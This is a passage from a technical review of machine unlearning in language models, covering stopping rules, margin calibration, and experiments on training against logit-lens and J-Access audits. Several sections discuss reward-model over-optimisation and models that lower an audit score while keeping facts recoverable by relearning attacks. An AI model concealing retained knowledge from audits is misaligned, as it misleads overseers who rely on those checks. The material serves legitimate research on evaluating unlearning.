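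Rewinding assumes that the developer can recognise the right checkpoint from average error. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) tracked membership-inference accuracy at every epoch of SCRUB and found that it did not always fall steadily. On MUFAC, a face dataset, accuracy on the forget set fluctuated sharply after epoch 13 and settled near 0.65 (chance is 0.5). In another case, the attack's accuracy dropped to 0.5 as soon as unlearning began, then slowly rose again as unlearning continued. Stopping when the score first reaches 0.5 can therefore produce a very different model from waiting for the score to settle.

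### One-sided and two-sided thresholds

Jang and colleagues' rule only requires a score to be low enough, whereas SCRUB's rewinding counts an error that is too high against a checkpoint as much as one that is too low.

For example, the never-taught version of Kaleem's Qwen3 model gave the true cities a mean log-probability of −11.4. Suppose an unlearning run produces checkpoints with means of −2, −11 and −35, and we allow a tolerance of 2 nats. The tolerance is needed because retrained models also differ from one another, as Yang and Yeung found.

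| Mean log-probability | Typical probability of the true answer | One-sided rule (−9.4 or lower) | Two-sided rule (−13.4 to −9.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 in 7 | Continue | Continue |
| −11 | 1 in 60,000 | Accept | Accept |
| −35 | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | Accept | Reject |

The one-sided rule does little harm if the developer checks after every small step, because the run ends soon after the score crosses the threshold. With rare checks or large steps, the run can go well past the threshold before it ends. Gradient ascent on TOFU's smallest task was at its best after only six steps, so a developer who checked only at the end of each epoch could easily miss that point.

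But even the two-sided rule does not show that the facts have been removed. The run started well above −11.4 and ended far below it, so it had to pass that level whatever was happening inside the model. Kaleem's frozen-layer models on Qwen3 ended at about −70, so they must also have passed through the accepted range. A checkpoint saved at that moment would have passed the two-sided test while its frozen layers still held the facts.

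The average can also hide uneven forgetting. If half of the facts are at −2 and half at −21, the mean is −11.5 and the checkpoint passes, although the model still gives half of the true answers a probability of about one in seven. A better rule would compare the whole distribution with the reference's, or check each fact. That would detect uneven forgetting but not suppression. Stopping when a probe reaches chance would also miss suppression, as Kaleem's RMU model showed.

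Frequent checks also make a false pass more likely. Suppose measurement noise gives an unfinished checkpoint a 5 per cent chance of passing. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false pass is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. Checks on neighbouring checkpoints are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but the developer should still confirm a pass on questions that were not used to decide when to stop.

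### What the more recent rules monitor

*Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) treats any fixed threshold as unreliable, because the right stopping point varies with the model, the data and the individual example. Its method, EGUP, gives each example its own target. Another language model is shown a few sample answers from a retrained model and writes a likely answer to each forget-set question. Training penalises the unlearned model for straying from these proxy answers. This restrains forgetting but does not end the run when the model reaches them.

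With NPO and a retain loss on TOFU's 5 per cent task, EGUP raised forget quality from 0.0878 to 0.7934. Writing the proxy answers took about 15 seconds, while unlearning a 7-billion-parameter model took 288 seconds. EGUP also gives more weight to forget-set examples that resemble the retained data, so the proxies may account for only part of the improvement. A developer who has never retrained a comparable model would have to guess what the sample answers look like.

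HAMU, from Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, monitors the cost of further forgetting. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and $g_r$ the gradient on the retain set. Their dot product $\kappa = g_r \cdot g_f$ is large when the two losses tend to rise and fall together. The developer specifies how much each step must raise the forget-set loss ($Q$) and how far it may move the weights ($R$). If

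$$\kappa > \kappa_2 = \sqrt{\|g_r\|^2\|g_f\|^2 - \frac{Q^2\|g_r\|^2}{R^2}},$$

then, to a first approximation, no allowed step can achieve this without also raising the retain-set loss. For example, let the gradients have lengths $\|g_r\| = 1$ and $\|g_f\| = 2$, with $R = 0.1$ and $Q = 0.12$. Then $\kappa_2 = \sqrt{4 - 1.44} = 1.6$, so the conflict becomes unavoidable once the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds 0.8.

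Chen and colleagues suggest that the developer consider stopping at this point. This is sensible for limiting damage, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone. If the forget and retain sets are very similar, $\kappa$ can exceed the threshold before the first step, when none of the knowledge has been removed. If the sets have little in common, $\kappa$ may never exceed the threshold, even when the model is far past the level of a retrained one. The threshold also depends on the developer's settings, since a larger $Q$ lowers it.

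Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, use a stopping rule to decide how much of the network to change. Their method, FOM-UL, ranks layers by the ratio of forget-set to retain-set gradient size and starts with the top few. If a measure of verbatim memorisation is still above a threshold such as 0.05, FOM-UL unlocks the next layer and continues. The run ends when the measure stops improving or the maximum number of epochs is reached, so it may finish without ever meeting the threshold. Ranjan and colleagues claim no formal guarantee of erasure.

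The threshold is one-sided, and the paper's comparison shows why that matters. The paper scores residual memorisation and privacy leakage from 0 to 10, and a leakage score of zero means the model matches the retrained one. For GPT-2 on TOFU, NPO with a retain loss reduced memorisation from 9.0 to 2.1, but leakage only from 9.5 to 8.1. FOM-UL with gradient ascent left more memorisation (3.0) but much less leakage (3.1). A developer who stopped on memorisation alone would have preferred the NPO model, even though its leakage was much further from the retrained model's.

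Ranjan and colleagues also point out that many developers compress a model after unlearning by rounding its weights, which can undo small changes. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1 and unlearning moves one from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5. Stopping at the earliest acceptable checkpoint makes this more likely because it tends to leave the weights close to their original values. A developer who plans to release the compressed model should therefore apply the stopping rule to that version.

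In *Go Beyond Your Means*, Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025) aim for the unlearned model to do as well on the forget set as the original model did on its test set, within a tolerance. For speech recognition, one of the tasks they study, this becomes a threshold on the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or extra words divided by the number of words in the true transcript. If the original model has a word error rate of 10 per cent on new recordings and 3 per cent on the recordings to forget, unlearning should stop when the second figure is near 10 per cent.

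This target is easy to compute and suits a request to delete particular recordings. But Shamsian and colleagues also mention a user who wants the system not to transcribe any of his recordings. A model that had never heard him would probably still transcribe most of what he said, as it does for other strangers. Stopping at the error rate for strangers would therefore approximate retraining without giving him what he asked for. He needs a higher error rate, so the right stopping level depends on the request as well as the model.

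### Stopping at a target margin

In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a stopping rule with letting the run finish. Their rule uses the answer margin, which is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of the most likely wrong token. If these tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5, the margin is $\log(0.01/0.5) \approx -3.9$. They measure the margin at the position in each answer where the model is least certain, average it over the forget set, and subtract the retrained reference's average to get a gap. The gap is zero when the model's average margin matches the reference's.

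Ordinary unlearning ended with a positive gap in 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, and the one exception had lost its general abilities. A rule to stop at a gap of zero would never have ended those runs, and a rule to stop when the margin levelled off would have ended them too early. Kaleem's NPO models, by contrast, fell far below the never-taught level in log-probability. The two studies used different models and measures, so whether a run has gone too far may depend partly on what the developer monitors.

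Yin and colleagues therefore applied their rule to margin calibration, a short extra round of training that lowers the margin. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the full round left the gap at −31 nats on average. The rule stopped training once the gap on a held-out batch reached a threshold of −2, −5 or −10. They tested the rule on models from five unlearning methods, including CRNPO, a variant of NPO meant to resist relearning. In each cell below, the first number is model utility (higher is better). The second is the word overlap (ROUGE) between the model's answers and the forgotten ones after an attacker has fine-tuned the model on 20 other forget-set examples (lower is better).

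| Starting method | Full round | Stop at −2 | Stop at −5 | Stop at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.109 / 0.158 | 0.000 / 0.222 | 0.000 / 0.272 | 0.000 / 0.102 |
| NPO | 0.211 / 0.246 | 0.183 / 0.271 | 0.236 / 0.269 | 0.212 / 0.257 |
| SimNPO | 0.179 / 0.025 | 0.079 / 0.191 | 0.002 / 0.216 | 0.010 / 0.221 |
| UNDIAL | 0.207 / 0.282 | 0.233 / 0.292 | 0.197 / 0.262 | 0.232 / 0.275 |
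| CRNPO | 0.040 / 0.206 | 0.076 / 0.212 | 0.091 / 0.223 | 0.042 / 0.217 |

The results don't consistently show the expected trade-off, in which stopping earlier saves some utility but weakens protection. For NPO, UNDIAL and CRNPO, the changes are small and go both ways, and the table gives no spread across seeds, so some of them may be noise. For SimNPO, all three stops gave lower utility and weaker protection than the full round. For gradient difference, utility fell to zero at every stop, including after a fixed 20 or 40 steps, but was 0.109 after the full round. Yin and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from the direction of the training updates rather than the length of training. Strengthening the term that preserves the model's general behaviour worked better, raising utility to 0.221 and lowering the overlap after the attack to 0.049.

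They describe the margin target as only half of a stopping rule and say the other half should monitor membership inference and general capability. The full round's results show why. SimNPO's average AUROC over five membership tests fell from 0.889 to 0.129. As with a probe that scores below chance, this drop is no sign of success, because 0.129 is nearly as far from 0.5 as 0.889 is. The average AUROC fell for 13 of the 14 methods that Yin and colleagues tested, but the tests' typical distance from chance shrank for only six. On a benchmark of news articles, that distance grew from 0.028 to 0.228.

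The margin can also fail to reveal a collapse in general capability. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 0.25. After margin calibration, the MMLU score of the 1-billion-parameter RMU model fell from 0.468 to 0.268. Two other methods also ended close to chance, at 0.256 and 0.287. The 8-billion-parameter RMU model lost only 0.015, so a limit set on a small model may not carry over to a larger one.

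Yin and colleagues have not yet built the combined rule, and its targets may conflict. They prove that an attacker with a limited number of fine-tuning steps can raise the margin only by a limited amount, so a gap far below zero helps protect against relearning. The retrained reference has a gap of zero and needs no such protection, because it has no forgotten answers to recover. Each nat below zero takes the unlearned model further from that reference and can make the forgotten examples easier to identify. Every checkpoint might therefore fail a rule that requires robustness, membership scores near chance and intact capability, as happened in Gulati and Wunder's audit on paper abstracts.

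## Training a model to lower an internal trace of the knowledge

A developer can also add a diagnostic to the unlearning loss, which then becomes

$$L = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{audit}},$$

where $L_{\text{audit}}$ is a differentiable version of an internal score, such as a logit-lens reading, and $\lambda$ is its weight. The score will probably fall, but it could do so without any knowledge leaving the model.

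### Why the penalty might only hide the knowledge

The argument has three premises. The diagnostic detects the knowledge through one channel, such as one direction in the hidden states of certain layers. Some weight changes close that channel but leave the knowledge elsewhere in the network. Gradient descent favours the change that lowers the audit score fastest with the least harm to the rest of the loss. If closing the channel meets that criterion better than removing the knowledge does, training will close the channel.

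A toy model shows how this could happen. It stores a fact in two hidden coordinates, $h = (1, 1)$, and its output is $w_1h_1 + w_2h_2$. Both output weights start at 1, so the output is 2. An unlearning method sets both weights to zero, which makes the output 0 but leaves $h$ unchanged. The audit measures only the first coordinate, so the developer adds the penalty $h_1^2$. Its gradient with respect to $h$ is $(2h_1, 0)$, so training leaves the second coordinate unchanged and ends at $h = (0, 1)$ with an audit score of zero. An attacker can then restore the original output of 2 by changing the second output weight from 0 to 2. If training had removed the fact, $h$ would be $(0, 0)$ and no output weights could restore it.

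In this toy model, the penalty doesn't make recovery easier. Before the penalty, the attacker could restore the output by setting both weights to 1, a move of length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$. Afterwards, the shortest move has length 2. Hiding a fact from the audit therefore explains why recovery might not get much harder, but not why it would get easier.

The toy example also assumes that training can change one coordinate without the other. In a real network, both usually depend on shared earlier weights. Let $h_1 = a u_1$ and $h_2 = a u_2$, with all three weights starting at 1. The penalty $(a u_1)^2$ has equal gradients in $a$ and $u_1$, so they shrink together. When both reach 0.1, the audit score is 0.0001. The penalty has also weakened the copy that the audit does not measure, because $h_2$ has fallen to 0.1 and the attacker needs an output weight of 20. But if other facts depend on $a$,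 a loss on the retain set will hold it near 1. Training then shrinks $u_1$ alone, and $h_2$ stays near 1. So whether the premise about the easiest change holds depends on the network and on how strongly the developer protects everything else.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimised rewards

The argument is an example of Goodhart's law, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) state in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They studied reward models, networks that imperfectly predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers train language models to score well on these reward models.

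Measuring the resulting damage with human judges would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its judgements, and then optimised language models against the imitations. The true score rose at first and later fell. When the optimisation consisted of generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the best imitation score, the true score followed

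$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output distribution has moved from its starting point. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the imitation. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the true score peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. Picking from more answers than that makes the true score worse. Reinforcement learning gave a curve with a different formula, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, that also rises and then falls.

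Well-behaved random noise in the imitation cannot explain the fall, because with such noise, selecting harder would still improve the true score, as it did with the 100 unlearned candidates. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must be of another kind or that some other flaw caused the fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a reward model.

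For unlearning, the audit score corresponds to the imitation, and resistance to relearning corresponds to the truth. The comparison supports the worry about internal penalties only in part, because some optimisation against an imperfect score helped, and larger imitations trained on more data allowed more of it. Goodhart's law does not predict the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm. A light penalty on an internal trace could therefore help even if a heavy one does harm, and a heavier penalty might be workable if the diagnostic reads more of the network.

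### Losses built from the logit lens

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, trained against an internal reading before most of the current diagnostics existed. They deleted facts one at a time from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with two editing methods. ROME changes the feed-forward weights of a single layer, and MEMIT changes those of several. They then tried to recover each fact, counting an attack as successful if the answer was among its 20 candidates.

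One attack collects the tokens that the logit lens ranks highest at each layer. A second collects the tokens whose logit-lens probability rises or falls most between neighbouring layers, since a deleted answer often appears in the middle of the network and disappears before the end. The third samples answers to rephrased questions and needs no access to hidden states.

Patil and colleagues built two losses to stop the first attack. The margin loss is

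$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\max\left(0,\ D^{(\ell)}_{\text{answer}} - D^{(\ell)}_{k} + m\right),$$

where $D^{(\ell)}_{\text{answer}}$ is the answer's logit-lens probability at layer $\ell$, $D^{(\ell)}_k$ is that of the $k$-th most likely token, and $m$ is a margin. If the $k$-th token has a probability of 0.02 and $m$ is 0.01, an answer at 0.10 contributes 0.09, and one at or below 0.01 contributes nothing. The entropy loss instead flattens the whole logit-lens distribution at each layer, so that no token stands out. The table compares both with a baseline that only lowers the answer's final probability, and gives the percentage of facts that each attack recovered.

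| Editing method, dataset | Loss | Top tokens | Rising or falling tokens | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | Baseline | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 |
| | Margin | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 |
| | Entropy | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 |
| ROME, zsRE | Baseline | 41.4 | 43.8 | 15.6 |
| | Margin | 31.3 | 56.8 | 18.5 |
| | Entropy | 2.9 | 2.4 | 18.5 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | Baseline | 39.2 | 46.2 | 34.1 |
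| | Margin | 19.4 | 38.3 | 42.8 |
| | Entropy | 34.2 | 39.0 | 50.8 |
| MEMIT, zsRE | Baseline | 42.5 | 42.1 | 22.2 |
| | Margin | 53.5 | 72.5 | 28.2 |
| | Entropy | 39.9 | 38.1 | 29.7 |

The margin loss results fit the premise that a diagnostic measures one channel. With ROME on CounterFact, the loss nearly stopped the attack it was built for but did little against the other logit-lens attack. Judging from the formula, this is probably because an answer just outside the top $k$ adds nothing to the loss but can still rise and fall visibly between layers. The entropy loss allows less of this movement, and with ROME it stopped both attacks on both datasets. How much a loss hides from similar diagnostics therefore depends on how broadly it acts. With MEMIT, though, neither loss worked well.

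Rephrased questions recovered more facts after either lens loss than after the baseline in all four settings. Whether the lens losses seem to trade one leak for another depends on the baseline, because training GPT-J to answer with the word "dummy" left it about as open to rephrasing as the lens losses did in three of the four settings. Patil and colleagues also tried training on paraphrases, which stopped attacks that used those paraphrases. Stopping attacks that used new ones required editing so aggressively that accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 27.8 points.

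None of these attacks fine-tunes the model, so the experiment does not show how easily the model would relearn the facts. *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) extends the attacks to models that take images and adds one that fine-tunes on unrelated data before reading the logit lens. It also adds a lens attack that uses how the layer-to-layer change itself varies, so a loss would have to block this source of information too.

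The two lens losses did worse when Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, applied them to 50 memorised email addresses at once in Llama-3-8B. On a scale where 100 means that at least one key token of an address had left the model's top 100 predictions, the margin loss scored 64 and the entropy loss 70. But the model could then complete only about 20 per cent of the addresses it was supposed to keep. Patil and colleagues had deleted single facts, which may explain the difference, and Ashuach and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method. Still, hiding the addresses from the logit lens was hard to do here without damaging others, which weakens the assumption that concealing knowledge is always easier than removing it.

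Ashuach and colleagues' own method, REVS, uses no gradient descent. It finds the neurons that promote a sensitive token, converts each into scores for words, lowers that token's score and converts the result back into a neuron. On the email task, the model kept 66 per cent of the other addresses. REVS also resisted extraction well, but the attacks all read hidden states as scores for words, the same space in which REVS makes its edits. Ashuach and colleagues leave tests with trained probes to future work. Until someone runs them, REVS could be either removing the information or only hiding it from these attacks.

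Older evidence indicates that a model can be trained to defeat a probe on its hidden states and still keep the information. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text classifiers together with a probe that predicted the writer's demographic group, and trained each classifier to make its probe fail. The probe's accuracy fell to chance, but a new classifier, trained afterwards on the same hidden representations, still recovered the attribute substantially more often than chance. According to *BLIND* (2022), the new classifier had the same architecture as the defeated probe, so recovering the information did not require a stronger classifier. *BLIND* adds that later methods by Ravfogel and colleagues leak less information than this kind of training does. The result does not show that every loss on hidden states hides information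 in this way.

### Training against J-Access

Song and colleagues tested the argument by training with a penalty on J-Access, the share of silent questions on which the forgotten author is still readable in the middle layers. They used penalty weights of 0, 5 and 10, with three random seeds each. They then ran a relearning attack and counted the answers that came back. They also measured the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), where higher values mean deeper deletion.

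For comparison, they included models trained without the penalty, some of which had a high UDS ("deep") and others a low one ("shallow").

| Model | J-Access | UDS | Model utility | Revival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.283 |
| Penalty weight 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.347 |
| Penalty weight 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.387 |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.025 |
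| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.800 |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | not given | 0.000 |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | not given | 0.695 |
| IdkDPO | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.020 |

The penalty lowered J-Access, barely changed UDS and raised revival by about a third. Song and colleagues conclude that training suppressed the evidence that the audit reads but left in place the knowledge that supports recovery. The flat UDS is good evidence for the premise that J-Access reads only one channel, because removing the knowledge should have increased both the depth of deletion and the resistance to relearning. This is over-optimisation under the strict definition in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, in which a better proxy score comes with a worse true score.

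The results on the deep models show that the attack distinguishes good unlearning from bad, so it does not always produce the revival seen in the penalised models. They do not show that training for a high UDS would work, because J-Access had also looked promising on models trained with other losses.

The experiment has several weaknesses. The first step produced most of the fall in J-Access, from 0.67 to 0.57. Doubling the weight lowered it by only another 0.02, while revival rose by a further 0.04. Even the lowest score, 0.55, is far above the 0.05 to 0.15 of the models that resisted the attack. So the penalty never closed the channel as completely as in the toy case, and a model trained to a J-Access of 0.1 might behave differently. Gao and colleagues' curves also rise before they fall, and a penalty weight of 1 might lie on the rising part.

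The loss of utility is evidence against the premise that gradient descent can hide the authors with little damage to the model. If it had done so, utility should have stayed near 0.53 instead of falling to 0.47. The damage could also bias the revival figures in either direction. Damaged models often recover less because they struggle to answer anything. But general damage may also have removed some answers before the attack, and a little fine-tuning on questions and answers could restore them. Those answers would count as revived although the penalty had not hidden them. Checking whether lost retain-set answers also came back would correct for this. Attacking the retrained reference in the same way does not, because the reference was never damaged.

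A related problem is that an answer counts as revived only if the model failed to give it before the attack. Suppose two models can answer the same 80 of 100 questions after the attack, but the first could answer 50 of these beforehand and the second only 40. Then 30 answers revive in the first model and 40 in the second, which are 60 and 67 per cent of their suppressed answers. The attacker still gets the same knowledge from both. A penalty that only suppressed a few more answers could therefore raise revival without making the model more vulnerable. Counting the correct answers after the attack would show whether the attacker had gained more knowledge.

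With only three seeds per setting, even if every run with a weight of 10 had revived more than every run with a weight of 0, that order would arise by chance once in 20 times. A steady rise across all nine runs would be stronger evidence, but the main table doesn't show the spread between seeds.

UDS is also less decisive in this range than the deep and shallow models suggest. Lee and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.77 best separated models trained with the forget set from models trained without it. At that threshold, the model with a penalty weight of 5 would pass and the one with no penalty would fail, although the passing model revived more. IdkDPO's UDS was only slightly higher, at 0.81, but it had almost no revival.

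The experiment also covers only one penalty and one benchmark of invented authors, which matters most for the premise about gradient descent. J-Access is a count of top-ten hits and so is not differentiable. The penalty therefore has to be a smooth substitute, and another substitute could favour different weight changes. Losses on hidden states also differ in their effects. Goel and colleagues found that RMU, which acts on the entire hidden state instead of one reading, removed 0.84 bits of information about forget-set membership from a Qwen model, compared with 0.25 for gradient ascent. But they measured this only at the last layer, and Kaleem's RMU model still relearned its facts quickly, perhaps because the layers below the edit were intact.

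The evidence that this penalty failed is therefore stronger than the evidence for why revival rose. Concealment would explain why the audit score fell while the depth of knowledge stayed the same, but the rise in revival needs another cause, such as general damage, the way revival is counted, or a change that made the stored facts easier to recover by fine-tuning.

### A logit-lens loss with better results

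Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, also trained on a logit-lens reading, and their method usually beat the alternatives. They first copied single hidden states from a model trained on TOFU's invented authors into the retrained reference. The reference alone predicted 61 per cent of the forget-set tokens correctly, since many are ordinary words, and with the copied state it predicted all of them. The state at some middle layer must therefore already determine the token, and even a model never trained on those authors can turn that state into the right word. The layer at which this became possible varied widely between tokens.

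TULIP estimates that layer separately for each token, as the earliest one from which the logit lens ranks the token first all the way to the output. At that layer it applies the loss

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\langle \phi(h), w_t\rangle}{\|\phi(h)\|\,\|w_t\|}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\phi(h)$ is the normalised hidden state and $w_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score token $t$. The loss is zero when the two are perpendicular, in which case the logit lens gives the token a score of zero. Because of the square, a strongly negative score costs as much as a strongly positive one. This gives the loss a floor that gradient ascent lacks, although nothing guarantees that the retrained reference would also score zero. A second term keeps the hidden states for retain-set text close to their original values at every layer.

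On TOFU's 5 per cent task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, TULIP had an average forget quality of 0.89, compared with 0.24 for NPO and 0.54 for the best alternative, LUNAR, which steers hidden states towards refusals. TULIP lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.7 to 37.0 per cent (guessing gives 25), while RMU lowered it to 45.2. TULIP also reduced the general knowledge score from 58.9 to 52.8 per cent, though RMU lowered it slightly more. LUNAR did better than TULIP on TOFU's 10 per cent task with a smaller Llama model, with a forget quality of 0.37 compared with 0.16.

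TULIP also penalises one direction at one layer, but it did not fail as the toy case did, perhaps because its design makes concealment harder. The gradient for each token reaches only the layers up to the chosen one, so training cannot satisfy the loss by changing later layers, and the retain term discourages large changes elsewhere. If this explanation is right, closing the channel is not always the easiest way to lower the loss. Forgetting was worse when Kim and colleagues applied the loss earlier in the network. They attribute this to later layers recovering the token, which is what the concealment argument predicts.

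A method that is good at finding traces of knowledge may not be the best one for choosing the layer at which to apply the training loss. The logit lens located the layer where a token was complete more accurately than the Jacobian lens that J-Access uses. Kim and colleagues suspect that the Jacobian lens can predict a token before the model has finished forming it. That would be useful in an audit, but in training it would place the loss at too early a layer.

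The results still do not show that TULIP removes knowledge, because forget quality and WMDP accuracy both measure outputs. Rephrasing the questions lowered forget quality only to 0.81, and storing the weights in 8 bits left it at 0.92. With 4 bits it dropped to 0.30, below RMU and LUNAR. Rounding adds no information, so the drop could mean some of the knowledge was still there. Kim and colleagues suggest that a change along a single direction may be too small to survive coarse rounding. However, forget quality is a p-value and can change for other reasons. RMU's rose from 0.14 to 0.50 after 8-bit rounding, which presumably removed no knowledge.

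The robustness tests do not include a relearning attack, the test on which the J-Access penalty did badly, so TULIP's success is compatible with the penalty's failure. A loss on an internal trace can make a model's outputs look more like those of a retrained model and still leave the facts easy to relearn.

### Training on activation-patching depth

UDS detected knowledge that the logit lens missed, so it might be a better training target than a lens reading. No published work appears to have used it, or any other measure of activation-patching depth, as a training loss. TULIP comes close, but its patching experiment only motivates the choice of layer, and its loss uses the logit lens.

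Lee and colleagues propose using UDS to choose settings. When they added it to their selection score, the preferred learning rate for NPO rose from 0.00002 to 0.00005, and the chosen model's UDS rose by 0.199. For AltPO, the preferred run length rose from 5 to 10 epochs, but UDS rose by only 0.016. Selecting on a score tends to raise that score, so these gains do not show that an attack would recover fewer answers.

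The concealment argument would apply less strongly to a UDS loss. UDS uses the original model's later layers to decode the hidden state, and these can recover more information than a fixed conversion into words. But training also changes the unlearned model's own later layers, so it could rotate the hidden state at layer 10 and have layer 11 rotate it back. The original model could not decode the rotated state, so UDS at layer 10 would rise even though the unlearned model could still make full use of the fact. Freezing the later layers would prevent this particular form of concealment, at least until an attacker fine-tuned them.

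The formula would also need changes. UDS clips each layer's erasure ratio to between 0 and 1. The upper limit is useful in training because the gradient vanishes once the model reaches the reference's level, so over-suppression isn't rewarded. The lower limit is a problem because it can also remove the gradient at a layer where the knowledge is fully intact. In Lee and colleagues' example of the author who writes historical fiction, the unlearned model's state at layer 7 slightly improved the original's prediction, so the ratio was negative and was clipped to zero, which would leave training with no signal from that layer.

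Each training step would also require a separate patched forward and backward pass for every layer scored. Without a retrained model as a reference, there would be no target level at which to stop lowering the loss.

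## Training on output probabilities and per-example signals

The J-Access penalty and TULIP both act on hidden states. A developer can also train on the probabilities that the model gives to its answers. These probabilities take less computation, and they have a natural target, which is their level in a model that never learned the facts. But they can fall while the knowledge stays intact, as they did in Kaleem's frozen-layer models, so an output loss is more convincing if it also makes the facts harder to relearn. Margin calibration, for which Yin and colleagues designed their stopping rule, has the most evidence that it does this.

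### Where ordinary unlearning stops

The answer margin, which Yin and colleagues' stopping rule monitors, compares the correct token $y_t$ at position $t$ with its strongest competitor:

$$m_\theta(t) = \log p_\theta(y_t) - \log \max_{v \neq y_t} p_\theta(v),$$

where both probabilities depend on the question and the earlier part of the answer. A model's gap is its average margin on the forget set, taken where it is least certain of each answer, minus the retrained reference's.

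On TOFU's 10 per cent task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the reference's average margin was −4.0, so at a typical position of this kind some wrong token was about 55 times as likely as the right one. The models from 14 unlearning methods had average margins between −2.3 and −0.1, all closer to zero than the reference's. The paper calls this pattern the margin cliff, and it held for 41 of 42 models across three sizes.

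The gap also tracks how much an attacker recovers. Its rank correlation with word overlap with the true answers after relearning was 0.91, 0.89 and 0.78 for the three model sizes. However, these figures pool each method's model before and after margin calibration, and any treatment that lowered both quantities would produce a high correlation. Recalculating from the published figures for the smallest model gives about 0.60 for the 14 models before calibration and 0.74 for the 14 after it. The link is therefore weaker than the pooled figures suggest, but it doesn't depend entirely on the pooling.

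The margin's usefulness may depend on the benchmark. On MUSE-News, which uses news articles, 11 of 13 unlearned models were already within 1.1 nats of the reference. Yin and colleagues conclude that the margin is less informative on long passages.

### Why the push fades

The unlearning loss lowers the probabilities of the forgotten tokens, but the retain loss raises them again because the forget and retain sets share much of their wording. On TOFU, 44 per cent of the distinct two-word sequences in the forget set also occur in the retain set. Training settles where these two effects balance.

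NPO calculates its weight $W$ from the probability of the whole answer, so the training signal can fade early. If 20 tokens of an answer have each fallen to a tenth of their original probability, the whole answer is at most $10^{-20}$ times as likely as before. With $\beta = 0.1$, $W$ is then about 0.02. This weight applies to every token in the answer, so training barely lowers the probability of a name that the model still predicts confidently.

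Yin and colleagues prove that the gap is positive whenever the correct tokens' average log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, stay above the reference's margin. This condition held in 34 of the 42 models they measured. It might hold for ten of the 14 methods because their push against the correct tokens fades as those tokens' probabilities fall. The other four, including gradient difference and RMU, keep pushing at low probabilities, and for these Yin and colleagues assume that the retain loss keeps the log-odds up.

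Margin calibration adds a loss whose push depends on the distance from the reference instead of the answer's probability:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(1+e^{\kappa(m_\theta(t)-m_{\text{ref}}(t))}\right)\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the retrained reference's margin and $\kappa = 5$ sets how sharply the loss bends. Its slope with respect to the margin is 0.993 one nat above the reference, 0.5 at the reference and 0.007 one nat below. A model can therefore not escape the push by making the answer unlikely, only by ranking it as low as the reference does. The method runs for 80 steps on a model that has already undergone unlearning. The original unlearning loss keeps running, and a small penalty discourages changes in the model's answers to general instructions.

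A loss with this slope should bring the margin to just below the reference's level, but the average gap after calibration was −31 nats. Individual gaps ranged from about +2 for UNDIAL, which stayed above the reference, to −96 for PDU, which is related to gradient difference. The new loss has almost no slope that far below the reference, so most of the overshoot probably comes from the original losses or from updates for some tokens that also lower the margins of others. Gradient difference, which ended at −91, fits the first explanation because its downward push doesn't weaken as the margin falls.

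### Gains against relearning

Calibration reduced recovery in every attack Yin and colleagues tried. The table gives the 1-billion-parameter model's average word overlap with the true answers on questions the attacker did not train on. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the attacker trains instead of the whole network.

| Attack | Methods averaged | Before calibration | After calibration |
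|---|---|---|---|
| Small adapter, 20 examples | 14 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Larger adapter, 20 examples | 5 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Learned prompt of 100 vectors | 5 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| All weights, 50 examples | 5 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

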